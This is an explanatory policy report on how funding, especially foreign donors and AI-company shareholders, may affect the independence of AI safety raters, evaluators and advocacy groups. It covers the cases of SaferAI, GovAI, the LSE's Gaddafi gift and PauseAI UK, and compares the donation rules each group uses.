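SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores twelve AI developers on how well they manage risk, using 65 criteria that it adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic consistently comes first. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's primary funder, that an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board comments on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

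SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score. In October 2024 it cut the rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because Anthropic's revised safety policy replaced some precise commitments with vaguer ones. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, equivalent to 1.75 on the old scale and just ahead of OpenAI's 33%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but its figures show only two, and the second may partly reflect a change in how SaferAI calculates its scores.

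These downgrades are evidence that SaferAI is willing to criticise a company in which its main donor invested. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic still ranked first, and customers and legislators compare developers with one another. Ranking Anthropic below OpenAI would have hurt its shareholders more, and only two percentage points separated the two companies in 2025.

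The Future of Life Institute also rated Anthropic first in July 2025, with a C+, but Tallinn co-founded the institute, so its rating does little to confirm SaferAI's ranking. A group with no money from him could score the same companies against SaferAI's published criteria. If Anthropic still came first, there would be much less reason to suspect that his investment had affected SaferAI's ranking.

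Tallinn's money could also bias a rating in the opposite direction. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A donor who thinks every lab is moving too fast may be pleased by low scores, even for a company he part-owns. SaferAI's staff might therefore expect him to welcome harsh ratings of the whole industry, but be less sure how he would react if Anthropic came last.

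SaferAI's main donor owns Anthropic shares that could easily be worth far more than his grants. The size of his remaining stake is not public, but 0.1% of Anthropic would have been worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price. With a stake of that size, he would lose $11 million if the share price fell 1%. A safety rating is unlikely to move the price that much by itself, but a legislator reading SaferAI's table should know about this interest.

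Accounts of Tallinn's role on Anthropic's board conflict. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as a non-voting board observer but cites no document. The article also contains numerical errors, such as calling a possible $37.8 billion in donations roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as much. Tallinn is not among the directors Anthropic has announced, so he has no known vote on the board, and he may or may not have been an observer. An observer's seat would give him access to confidential information, but his financial interest in the company comes from his shares.

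Tallinn leaves much of the choice of grants to other people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints several "recommenders", who study the applications separately. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at an organisation, and how quickly that benefit falls as the organisation receives more. Software combines the estimates into a proposed list of grants. The donors choose how much weight to give each recommender, and they make the final decision.

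This procedure makes it harder for Tallinn to punish one group for one report, because he would have to overrule or discount people he had asked for advice. The conflict of interest remains, because both the recommenders and the applicants know whose money it is. An organisation that rates Anthropic would be better protected if Tallinn publicly gave up any say over its grants, or if other donors supplied most of its budget.

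An American donor can have the same conflict. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, and he is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's donations. He has reportedly moved a large part of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. A law aimed at foreign donors would cover Tallinn but not Moskovitz, even though both men invested in Anthropic and fund groups that study it.

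### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas accused the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, of lobbying in the United States without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). He made the accusation in a letter to the attorney general, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

The letter first argues that GovAI is foreign because its leaders are in Britain, most of its officers and directors are foreign citizens, and its American branch is a shell with a "virtual office". It then lists GovAI's political work. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy and spoken at a Senate forum, its staff had lobbied in Washington, and that week it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Finally, the letter argues that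 the exemption for academic work does not apply to a group that promotes policies.

These facts do not complete the legal case, because the letter does not make clear who was acting for whom. It calls GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" but concludes that GovAI itself should register. If GovAI is the principal, its agents would be the employees who lobbied for it in the United States, and the letter names none. If GovAI is the agent, someone abroad must have directed its work. The British institute is the obvious candidate, but organising a conference together does not show that the institute directed GovAI.

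Cruz reported no foreign donation to GovAI, whose funders have included Coefficient Giving. He objected more to foreign staff and ideas than to foreign money. His letter says no FARA exemption applies, but does not discuss the one for registered lobbyists.

Even so, it was reasonable to ask whether a foreign group's employees had followed the rules when they lobbied American officials. But much of the letter attacks European regulation of technology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* says that copying the European approach would hurt the technology industry in Texas. That may be a reason for a senator to object to GovAI's advice, but it has no bearing on whether GovAI had to register.

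Cruz asked the Justice Department to provide, by 12 December 2024, any registration by GovAI and the department's correspondence with the group. There is no known reply from the department, public answer from GovAI or enforcement action. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him more power to pursue the matter.

### From a Swiss grant to a bill in Congress

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's May 2026 report makes a much broader accusation. It describes three sources of foreign influence on what it calls the campaign against American AI: Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires. It does not name Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute or GovAI. It is mainly about opposition to data centres, which often comes from residents worried about electricity bills and water. AI safety groups, by contrast, are mostly concerned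 with what the models can do.

The two causes overlap. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide. A month later Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on AI as an existential threat, and two of its four speakers had Chinese government roles or affiliations. The Bitcoin Policy Institute presents the panel as the culmination of a foreign campaign. But the speakers appeared openly and at Sanders's invitation, after he had introduced the bill. Their presence shows that he wanted to hear from them, but it doesn't show that China shaped the bill.

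The institute says its clearest chain of influence begins with the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss:

1. In 2024 the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform.
2. On 8 December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform signed a letter demanding a national halt to new data centres. The campaign group Food & Water Watch organised the letter, and more than 230 organisations signed it.
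3. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill followed 107 days later, and the institute says that one section closely matches the letter's demands.

The grant appears in the foundation's own published list, but its purpose is disputed. A spokesperson for the foundation told Fox News that its grants to the organisations named were for "completely unrelated issues", and the institute offers no document that connects the grant to data centres. An unrelated grant may still help a campaign indirectly by freeing a group's other funds. But that is true of any donation to an organisation with several causes, and it does not show that the donor chose to support the campaign.

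The evidence that Wyss's money led Americans for Financial Reform to sign the letter is weaker. Nothing in the report suggests that the group would have refused to sign without the grant, and it was one of more than 230 signatories. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also names Greenpeace as a Wyss grantee and four signatories as recipients of money from the Oak Foundation, which the British billionaire Alan Parker set up. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* adds three more groups with foreign donors, bringing the total to nine, or about 4% of the signatories. There may be others, but without those nine the letter would still have had over 220 names.

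When campaigners ask Congress for something and sympathetic members agree, one would expect the bill to match the campaigners' letter. The institute treats the 107 days as a sign of "coordinated advocacy infrastructure". The signatories certainly coordinated with one another, because they signed the same letter, but the timing doesn't help to establish whether a foreign donor directed them. The institute's report leaves open whether its three sources of influence formally work together.

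The report's figures also weaken its claim about scale. It says that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy and that a "significant portion" now goes to the groups leading the opposition to data centres. Yet the only total it gives for such groups is the $39 million that twelve organisations received from foreign donors, about 2% of $2 billion. The two totals come from different studies and may cover different years, so the comparison is rough. But the $39 million went to the organisations as a whole, and much of it may have paid for work unrelated to data centres.

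### Chinese links and European philanthropy

The evidence about Singham is more serious than that about Wyss or Parker. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites an estimate that Singham put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times reported in 2023 that he worked closely with Chinese government media to spread Beijing's messages. One of the six, Tricontinental, has argued against American limits on chip exports since 2021, sometimes in language close to the Chinese foreign ministry's.

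Shared opinions are still poor evidence that a donor directs an organisation. Nvidia also opposes many chip export limits, because it wants to sell chips. Singham describes himself as a socialist and may have chosen organisations that already distrusted American foreign policy. The People's Forum, a New York activist group that he supports, openly defended his funding in 2021 and called him a "Marxist comrade".

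The anti-war group CodePink provides better evidence that a donor's money may have changed a position. Lynch and Jacobs (2026), in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, report that Singham supplied up to a quarter of its funding, and that it then softened its harsh criticism of China's human rights record. Most research on funding lacks this kind of comparison over time. However, Singham married CodePink's co-founder, Jodie Evans, in 2017, and she might have changed her mind without his money. The shift also concerned human rights in China, not AI.

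Even if Singham controlled everything CodePink published, the group might have little influence on the data-centre debate. Fox News opened its article on the institute's report with a CodePink video attacking a data centre in Utah. By early afternoon the day after CodePink posted it, a Monday, the video had 356 likes.

The Oak Foundation's supposed link to China is much more distant. The Bitcoin Policy Institute points to Oak's grants for reducing pollution from China's Belt and Road building programme, including one to a Beijing group that works with the Chinese government. A climate charity has an ordinary reason to fund such work in a country with very high emissions. The institute's report shows that Oak has funded projects in China, but not that China has influenced Oak's grants in America.

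News coverage has blurred these differences. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* says the report identifies Swiss, British and Chinese billionaires, although Singham is American. A reader could easily conclude that a Chinese tycoon was paying for the protests.

### What other investigators found

Researchers who looked for a Chinese campaign against American data centres have found only a small one. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. The operators pretended to be Americans. According to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, OpenAI saw no sign that the operators had succeeded, and its lead investigator said the debate had begun before they joined it.

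OpenAI reported that the Chinese campaign against data centres had little effect. This is more believable from OpenAI than from an opponent of data centres, because OpenAI wants many more of them and would have gained from finding a powerful campaign. Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed the subject for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition (*China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*). Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not found much either. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but saw no need for them because many Americans already strongly opposed data centres.

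Opposition to data centres is also far too widespread to be the work of a few nonprofits. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. Lindsay Owens, who runs a left-leaning think tank, told NOTUS that blaming nonprofits for such a movement was a conspiracy theory. Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute wants more data centres but also warned against pretending that public anxiety about AI is fake.

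NPR found that many wealthy promoters of the theory had invested in AI. After two organisations in Utah criticised his data-centre project, one of these promoters, the television investor Kevin O'Leary, accused them of working for China. Both denied it. He claimed that they had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR checked one group's tax records and found total revenue of about $200,000 in 2024.

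The Bitcoin Policy Institute has its own interests. NPR describes it as mainly an advocate for the crypto industry. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to be public policy director of Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. He has also been an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department oversees the tax authority that Republicans want to investigate these nonprofits. This background is a reason to check the report's inferences carefully, but it doesn't make the grant figures wrong, and most of them can be checked in public records.

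### What House Republicans asked for

On 21 July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) takes its three main concerns from the institute's report. It also cites OpenAI's June findings as a reason for concern, without mentioning that the Chinese accounts had little effect.

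The letter asks the department to examine whether groups properly disclose money connected to adversary governments, whether any should register under FARA, whether nonprofits are hiding foreign influence, and whether agencies need to coordinate better. These are mostly sensible questions. A group with a British or Swiss donor could answer the first question easily, because neither country is an American adversary. But the letter also raises "foreign-connected funding" in general, which would include Tallinn's gifts and British research grants.

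Jason Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, told NOTUS that his committee had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise protests against data centres. The money he has publicly identified came from Singham. In July he subpoenaed three groups that Singham supports: the People's Forum, Tricontinental and the news outlet BreakThrough News. The committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) says the groups must hand over their communications with foreign officials and records of foreign donors who gave more than $5,000. Smith had already asserted that Chinese state money was involved, and these records could show whether it was.

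The People's Forum denies wrongdoing. Its director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the inquiry a "witch hunt" and an attack on free speech (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). Its lawyer said the committee was targeting opinions that its leaders dislike. Smith's letters lend this some support, because they also mentioned the group's opposition to the war against Iran. But even if the group was targeted for its opinions, it could still have broken a disclosure law, so the records still matter.

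On 22 September Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Bessent and the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to Targeted News Service. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported their allegation that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits while running a campaign against American AI. The two chairmen had asked the IRS in April to examine groups in Singham's network.

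| Date | Request | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cruz asks the Justice Department for its records on GovAI | None |
| June 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Republicans ask the administration to investigate Chinese links to data-centre opponents | None |
| 21 July 2026 | Gooden and five colleagues ask the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked AI advocacy | None |
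| 21 July 2026 | Smith demands records from three Singham-funded groups | The People's Forum objects; no published findings |
| 22 September 2026 | Smith and Moolenaar write to the Treasury and the IRS about China and tax-exempt groups | None |

The most important official action is a New York grand jury's investigation of Singham, described by Lynch and Jacobs. It started with possible violations of FARA and grew to include whether he moved money unlawfully through nonprofits and lied on their tax returns. Fox News first reported the investigation in late June, before the July and September letters. Gooden's letter cites that coverage, so the letter cannot have caused the investigation. A charge over false tax returns could succeed without proof that China directed him.

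Removing a group's tax exemption would be difficult. Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the IRS would probably have to link the group to terrorism. In early September, Democratic senators reminded Bessent that senior executive officials may not ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), concerned reported plans to act against other left-leaning nonprofits. The ban covers the executive branch, so Smith can still write letters, but it limits what Bessent can lawfully do in response.

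### Foreign donors compared with AI companies

An AI company usually threatens an evaluator's independence more than a foreign donor does. A bad test result can delay the company's product or lower its value, while a foreign philanthropist with no shares in AI loses nothing from it. The company may also control something the evaluator cannot get elsewhere. Epoch AI could replace Tallinn with another donor, but if OpenAI refused to let an evaluator test an unreleased model, no other company could provide it.

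*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR, a Californian evaluator, has sought a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, to avoid depending on one. But it can test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic allow it to, and no law requires them to continue. Such an evaluator can carry on after losing a donor, but it cannot do its most important work without access to the models. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if it never takes their money.

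Campaign groups do not need access to models, so their donors have more influence over them than AI companies do. A foreign donor who provides most of a campaign's budget could seriously threaten its independence. A foreign donor who owns part of a lab has both a donor's influence and a financial interest in the lab. Tallinn has the same kind of interest in a good rating for Anthropic as Anthropic itself, though he cannot cut off SaferAI's access to the company.

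The concentration of American money is also a risk. Redwood Research, a Californian lab that studies AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It survived by spending its savings. The tax return does not explain the fall, which may only reflect when grants arrived, but a group with such uneven income has good reason to avoid upsetting a large donor. Coefficient Giving provides an estimated 30% to 40% of the money for AI safety research. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties have affected a grant.

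Money made at Anthropic could soon matter more to safety nonprofits than any foreign donor's. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated at up to $37.8 billion before the stock-market listing. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive up to $378 million, more than the $336 million that Coefficient Giving has provided for AI safety research since 2017. The pledge does not specify recipients. Conservative journalists have already begun to question money from people close to the company, as in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). That criticism concerns mostly American donors, so rules on foreign money would not address it.

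Britain's Alignment Project pools government and company money. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among its backers at the launch in July 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI promised $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), 21% of the £27 million total. It said the money would pay for more of the projects the fund had already vetted and would not influence the fund's choices. Amazon offered computing credits. Less is public about the terms for Anthropic and Microsoft.

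For a researcher in California, the British grant is foreign money, but OpenAI has a more direct interest in the findings. The fund weakens OpenAI's influence because the company does not choose the projects, and a researcher who criticises its models has no contract with it to lose. OpenAI could decline to contribute again, but the fund began without its money and could probably continue on a smaller scale.

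The British government isn't wholly neutral either. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services, and it wants their investment. If it ended a grant because the research embarrassed one of them, a foreign state would be withdrawing money to please an American company. Publishing each backer's exact terms and the reasons for ending each grant would make such a motive harder to hide.

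## Rules for accepting, limiting or refusing foreign money

Most foreign gifts to safety nonprofits are legal, so each nonprofit has to decide for itself which ones to take. Unlike the state funds that own shares in labs, donors have no votes to suspend, so a nonprofit must either refuse a gift or accept it on terms that protect its work. A nonprofit benefits from writing its rules before anyone makes an offer, because refusing becomes harder once a donor expects a yes. The London School of Economics (LSE) learned this from a gift it accepted in 2009.

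### The LSE and the Gaddafi foundation

In July 2009 the LSE agreed to accept £1.5 million from a foundation run by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. The money was for the school's Centre for Global Governance, in payments of £300,000 a year for five years. Saif, who had just completed a doctorate at the LSE, signed the agreement on the day of his graduation ceremony. The centre had received £300,000 by March 2011, according to BBC News' *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*. That month the school's director, Howard Davies, resigned over the gift, and the school asked Lord Woolf, formerly England's most senior judge, to investigate.

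The Woolf Inquiry's *An inquiry into the LSE's links with Libya* (2011) concluded that nobody had established where the money came from. An LSE fundraising committee had asked about its source in March 2009. Saif replied that it would come from private companies, and later named BP, Shell and British Gas. Nobody at the LSE checked with them. All three later told the inquiry, directly or through an adviser, that they had paid nothing. The chairman of the LSE's council, its governing body, was also the chairman of BP, so asking him might have exposed the problem. Nobody told him that Saif had named BP before the council approved the gift in June.

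After the school signed the agreement, Saif's assistant named three different companies, all working in Libya or bidding for work there. The LSE's fundraising office found that one of them had been convicted of paying bribes. The companies may have been paying for Saif's favour, although the inquiry could not establish whether they had paid anything. They were supposed to cover only the first three years, which left £600,000 with no named source.

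The same office had already written a note warning that the foundation depended entirely on Saif's will. About 25 million of the foundation's 27 million dinars of income came from a society his father had set up. The council never saw this note. Its members heard instead that the foundation was accredited by the United Nations. This sounded like a financial check, but it mainly meant that the foundation could help publicise the UN's work.

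Conflicts of interest made matters worse. David Held, the professor who had asked Saif for the gift, presented it to the council, although his own centre would receive the money. He joined the foundation's board five days after the council approved the gift, then presented it again when the council reconsidered it in October. Davies advised Libya's sovereign wealth fund, but he told the inquiry that refusing the donation would not have embarrassed him. Woolf found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put their own interests ahead of the school's.

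The agreement placed no academic restrictions on the money, but in its progress report the centre promised to "work with and consult the Gaddafi Foundation on all aspects" of the research programme that the foundation funded. Held said consulting the foundation gave it no power over decisions. His co-director, Mary Kaldor, feared that researchers could do nothing in Libya without the foundation's consent. The Woolf Inquiry did not decide whether the foundation had too much influence, so the case is much better evidence of a failed approval process than of distorted research.

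Woolf made fifteen recommendations. The main ones on donations were to write down who must check a gift, tell the fundraising office promptly about any possible donor, and set guidelines for relations with donors. He also wanted a committee to track all the LSE's dealings that might carry an ethical risk. The school's commercial arm had won £2.2 million of Libyan contracts, and Woolf thought nobody at the school had known the full extent of its Libyan links. An AI lab that sells shares, computing contracts and software to the same Gulf state could benefit from a similar overview.

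The LSE accepted all the recommendations, but arguments over donations continued. Matthews's *LSE to restart game of risk* reports that by the following May the school had drafted an ethics code, and a professor had criticised a £400,000 donation from the Chinese government in a submission to the drafting group. openDemocracy's *Fred Halliday was right* (2011) objected that Woolf had ignored a deeper cause, the combined pressure of companies and government on universities. The objection has some merit, because the British ambassador had encouraged Davies's work with Libya, and an ethics committee would have had to resist the government as well as the donor.

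### Refusing donors and checking their money

The simplest safeguard is to refuse whole classes of donor. METR, the Californian evaluator, does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. It also refuses donations that those employees direct, since they could otherwise recommend a gift through a donor-advised fund. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it had also never taken payment from these companies for running evaluations.

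A ban like this is easy to apply under pressure, because nobody has to judge whether a particular donor seems trustworthy. But it makes the evaluator more dependent on its other donors. Labs can also still withhold access to their models and the tokens (units of paid use) that they have given METR. The rule names employees, so it would not by itself exclude a sovereign fund that owns shares in a lab. METR says it will disclose in its assessments any conflicts it cannot resolve.

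It makes more sense to ban donors who would gain or lose from a group's findings, wherever they live, than to ban donors by nationality. A nationality ban would not exclude an American with shares in a lab. A group can also change nationality by reorganising. GovAI, the policy research group that Senator Cruz attacked as foreign in 2024, is now legally an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to GovAI's *Team*. A grant to the parent from a foundation in California is therefore domestic, even if it pays researchers in London.

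Organisations check the source of funds to identify hidden donors. The ACU, an association of Commonwealth universities, investigates anyone who gives £2,500 or more in a financial year. It requires donors to say where the money came from and whether they have links to a politically exposed person, meaning someone in or close to high public office. The fact-checking charity Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* rules out untraceable cash and scales other checks to the size of the gift. British universities also have to consider the new foreign influence register, which the University of Bristol's *Acceptance and refusal of donations policy* now takes into account.

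The LSE's experience suggests that institutions should also confirm the donor's answers with somebody else. Otherwise a check can amount to little more than writing down what the donor said. Woolf did not expect a university to investigate every gift so thoroughly, and thought it usually unnecessary to look behind a long-established foundation such as the Wellcome Trust. He also warned against refusing money that an institution could properly accept.

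Even a perfect check of where money comes from would not remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator that confirms its money comes from the government of Qatar still knows that its work might offend that government.

### Limiting what a funder can do

Capping each funder's share of income makes it easier for an organisation to survive losing a funder, but the level of the cap matters a great deal. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations refuses "primary funding" from governments and companies, but they can still give smaller amounts. A 15% cap is far stricter, and would ruin much of the AI safety field if it applied to everyone.

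Epoch AI gets about 96% of its published donations from one foundation. Suppose a similar group raises $10 million, with $9.6 million from its main funder and $400,000 from small donors. If each donor were capped at 15% of the group's income, the main funder could give only about $70,600, because the small donors' $400,000 would have to make up the other 85%. The group's income would fall by more than 95%. A strict cap is therefore practical only for donors who pose a particular risk, such as foreign states or shareholders in labs.

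A government could also get around a cap by giving through several funds. If it controlled seven, each could stay within a 15% cap while together they provided nearly the whole budget. The cap should therefore apply to the combined gifts of donors under common control, which again raises the problem of finding out who controls them.

Unrestricted multi-year gifts reduce two other risks, because the donor cannot choose the research question and the group does not have to seek renewal every year. This works only if the donor pays in advance or is firmly bound to pay. Woolf saw the length of the Gaddafi pledge as an added danger, because annual payments tied the LSE to an unstable regime for five years. If the LSE had received all £1.5 million at the start, Saif could not have used later instalments as leverage, though the school would have had far more money to account for when the regime fell.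 Every grant eventually ends, so staff may still become more careful not to offend the funder in the last year.

A contract should bar funders from choosing staff, sitting on the body that approves research, and seeing drafts before other outsiders do. When Saif suggested joining the advisory board of the centre he was funding, a written rule would have given the LSE an easy way to refuse. Such a rule would not stop researchers from avoiding a subject without being asked to, which nearly all the nuclear-policy analysts interviewed by Egeland and Pelopidas admitted to doing.

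Recusal, or withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest, would have stopped Held from presenting the gift to the council. But it does little about an institutional conflict, which affects everyone who might take over the decision.

Finally, a group needs a plan for returning money, because some problems emerge only after it has accepted a gift. Under its policy, the ACU refuses or returns gifts that come from unlawful activity. But a group may be unable to return money it has already spent on salaries. It could keep a doubtful donor's money in a separate account and release it gradually, so that it could return whatever it had not yet spent. It would also need legal advice before repaying a donor who might have stolen the money.

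### GovAI and PauseAI UK

GovAI advises governments and AI companies. PauseAI UK is a small group campaigning for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Their funding policies differ partly because GovAI's readers need to trust its analysis, while PauseAI UK needs to show that it represents real public concern.

GovAI's recusal rule goes further for people with a strong conflict, who must stay out of the decision and also withhold their opinions and anything else that might bias the people deciding. This is a good idea, because a respected founder could determine the outcome by sharing an opinion before leaving the room for the vote.

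GovAI could lift its ban on company money at any time, since it says only that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". The wording also does not exclude gifts from a company's employees, a foreign ministry or, arguably, a sovereign wealth fund. For those donors, GovAI relies on its general promise to refuse any donation that might compromise its independence or accuracy, and it judges each gift itself.

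That judgement could be difficult. In December 2025 GovAI published research by Amelia Michael on whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Michael found that the total costs were similar, and suggested that American companies might have other reasons to build there, such as subsidies. The Emirati government would probably have preferred a different answer. If it had been funding GovAI's work, readers would have had reason to doubt any finding that favoured the Emirates, and GovAI's staff would have had a reason to hesitate before publishing this one.

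The policy text is also out of date. It describes GovAI as a project under the authority of another charity, with its founder, Allan Dafoe, chairing the advisory board while he worked at Google DeepMind. But GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the group's first full year of independence, and Dafoe is now an affiliate rather than a director. This removes the most obvious conflict in the old arrangement. Another GovAI affiliate directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds GovAI. Affiliates don't have to take part in decisions, and the recusal rule covers them if they do, but Longview would need a similar rule for its own decisions about GovAI.

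GovAI has no published cap on the share of its funding that can come from one funder, and a low cap would cause it problems. In June 2025 it received a $2.8 million grant on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). The grant equalled almost 24% of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year, and it followed another grant a month earlier. The donor is American and not backed by a government, but GovAI would still find the money hard to replace.

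PauseAI UK accepts donations from people who work at AI companies, which METR does not. Some of these donors want to remain anonymous because they fear retaliation from their employers. Other donors want privacy for political reasons or to avoid requests from other charities. PauseAI UK says that much of the money available to it comes only on condition of anonymity. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group was short of funds, with running costs of around £100,000 a year and no funding confirmed beyond June 2026.

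PauseAI UK distinguishes between donors who are known to the group but not to the public and donors who are unknown even to the group. It rejects the second kind of anonymity, although it might seem safer because the group can't do favours for a donor it can't identify. Outsiders could never verify that the group really didn't know who the donor was, and the group could not check whether the donor was under sanctions. The donor could also reveal the gift privately whenever it wanted something in return.

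PauseAI UK therefore allows only the first kind. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide their name, email address and country of residence, which the group uses for a quick check on sanctions and political connections. Donors of more than £10,000 must also state their nationality, the account the payment will come from, how they got the money, and whether they are acting for a third party or a foreign power. They must also declare major financial interests in AI, except index funds. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. Similar rules apply to advisers who recommend donations, because one adviser may influence many donors.

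The group does not usually disqualify a donor for having a large holding in AI. It worries most about holdings that might lead a donor to push it in a particular direction, such as attacking Anthropic and leaving OpenAI alone. Its board must make sure such gifts are unrestricted, and the group will return the money if the donor tries to influence its strategy.

These are sensible questions, and more searching than anything in GovAI's policy, but a dishonest donor can lie. The LSE also asked Saif Gaddafi where his money came from, and he gave it two different answers. PauseAI UK can check the name on the bank account, but an agent of a foreign government could pay from an ordinary personal account. A donation of £10,000 would cover a tenth of the group's annual costs, so it could reasonably ask for documents before accepting that much.

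Outsiders must also trust the board. Its members have long supported PauseAI, and all but the director are unpaid. They would probably notice a donor who wanted to change the group's message. A government that already liked the message would be harder to detect, because it would not need to ask for changes. PauseAI UK points out that it wants an international pause, which would bind such a government too. This addresses the concern only partly at best, since a British campaign might slow only British companies.

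PauseAI UK also admits that secret donors make its cause look less respectable. It wants a pause to seem like common sense, which is harder when its own supporters won't fund it openly. Anonymity restricts what the group can say about people who have given nothing. There are so few likely donors that if it named those who refused, people could work out who had given.

The Scottish policy research group Murray Blackburn Mackenzie takes the opposite approach in *Our donations policy* (2026). It adapts the rules for British political parties and accepts overseas gifts only with full reporting. PauseAI UK would lose some donors if it copied this policy. It could instead publish the size of each large anonymous gift, the donor's country and any major AI holdings, and let an independent accountant check the records in confidence. Readers would then know whether foreign money was important to the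 group, though a detailed entry might identify a donor in such a small field.

### A sovereign fund's offer to an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator raises and spends $10 million a year. A sovereign fund offers it $2 million a year for two years for general costs. The fund owns part of a lab whose models the evaluator tests.

If the evaluator's other income stays the same, the fund will provide $2 million of its $12 million income each year, or 16.7%. If another donor who gives $1 million leaves after the first year, the fund's share will rise to 18.2% in the second. If the fund's money replaces existing donations instead of adding to them, its share will be 20% in both years.

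The main danger comes in the third year. If the evaluator spent the extra money on eight employees who cost $250,000 each, it would have a $2 million gap in its budget unless the fund renewed. Hiring only four people and saving the rest of the money would make the $4 million last four years and reduce the eventual gap to $1 million, or about 9% of an $11 million budget.

A 15% cap on the fund's share of total income would limit the fund to giving about $1.76 million a year, since the other $10 million must make up at least 85%. The table compares the options, assuming other income is steady and the evaluator spends each payment in the year it arrives.

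| | Accept everything | Accept under a 15% cap | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's payment each year | $2m | $1.76m | Nothing |
| Share of income, first year | 16.7% | 15% | 0% |
| Share of income, second year | 16.7% | 15% | 0% |
| Total over two years | $4m | $3.53m | Nothing |
| Gap in the third year | $2m | $1.76m | None |
| Jobs at risk | 8 | About 7 | None |

The cap costs the evaluator about $470,000, yet only one fewer job depends on the fund as a result. It could also make a funding crisis worse. If the other donor withdrew $1 million in the second year, the cap would fall to $1.59 million, and the evaluator would have to refuse more of the fund's money just when it was short of cash.

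Recusal adds some protection if anyone who negotiated the grant, or hopes to negotiate its renewal, stays out of testing the lab. But the people who write the report would still know that a shareholder in the lab pays for about seven of their colleagues. This institutional conflict remains even with both the cap and recusal, because the fund would still benefit from a good result and the evaluator would still want another grant.

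The evaluator could end the conflict by no longer testing that lab. This might be reasonable if the fund had invested in only one small company. But MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and an evaluator that stopped testing all three would give up much of its most important work for $2 million a year.

The evaluator should therefore refuse the offer. The $4 million would pay for sixteen person-years of testing, but an evaluator's reports are useful only if governments and the public believe them, and this evaluator can manage without the money. The decision would be closer if the evaluator were about to shut down, or if the fund owned no AI shares, in which case a cap and payment in advance might be enough.

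A fund that sincerely wanted more testing could instead give the $4 million to a pool run like Britain's Alignment Project, where OpenAI contributes money but does not choose the projects. The fund could not then punish an evaluator for a particular report.
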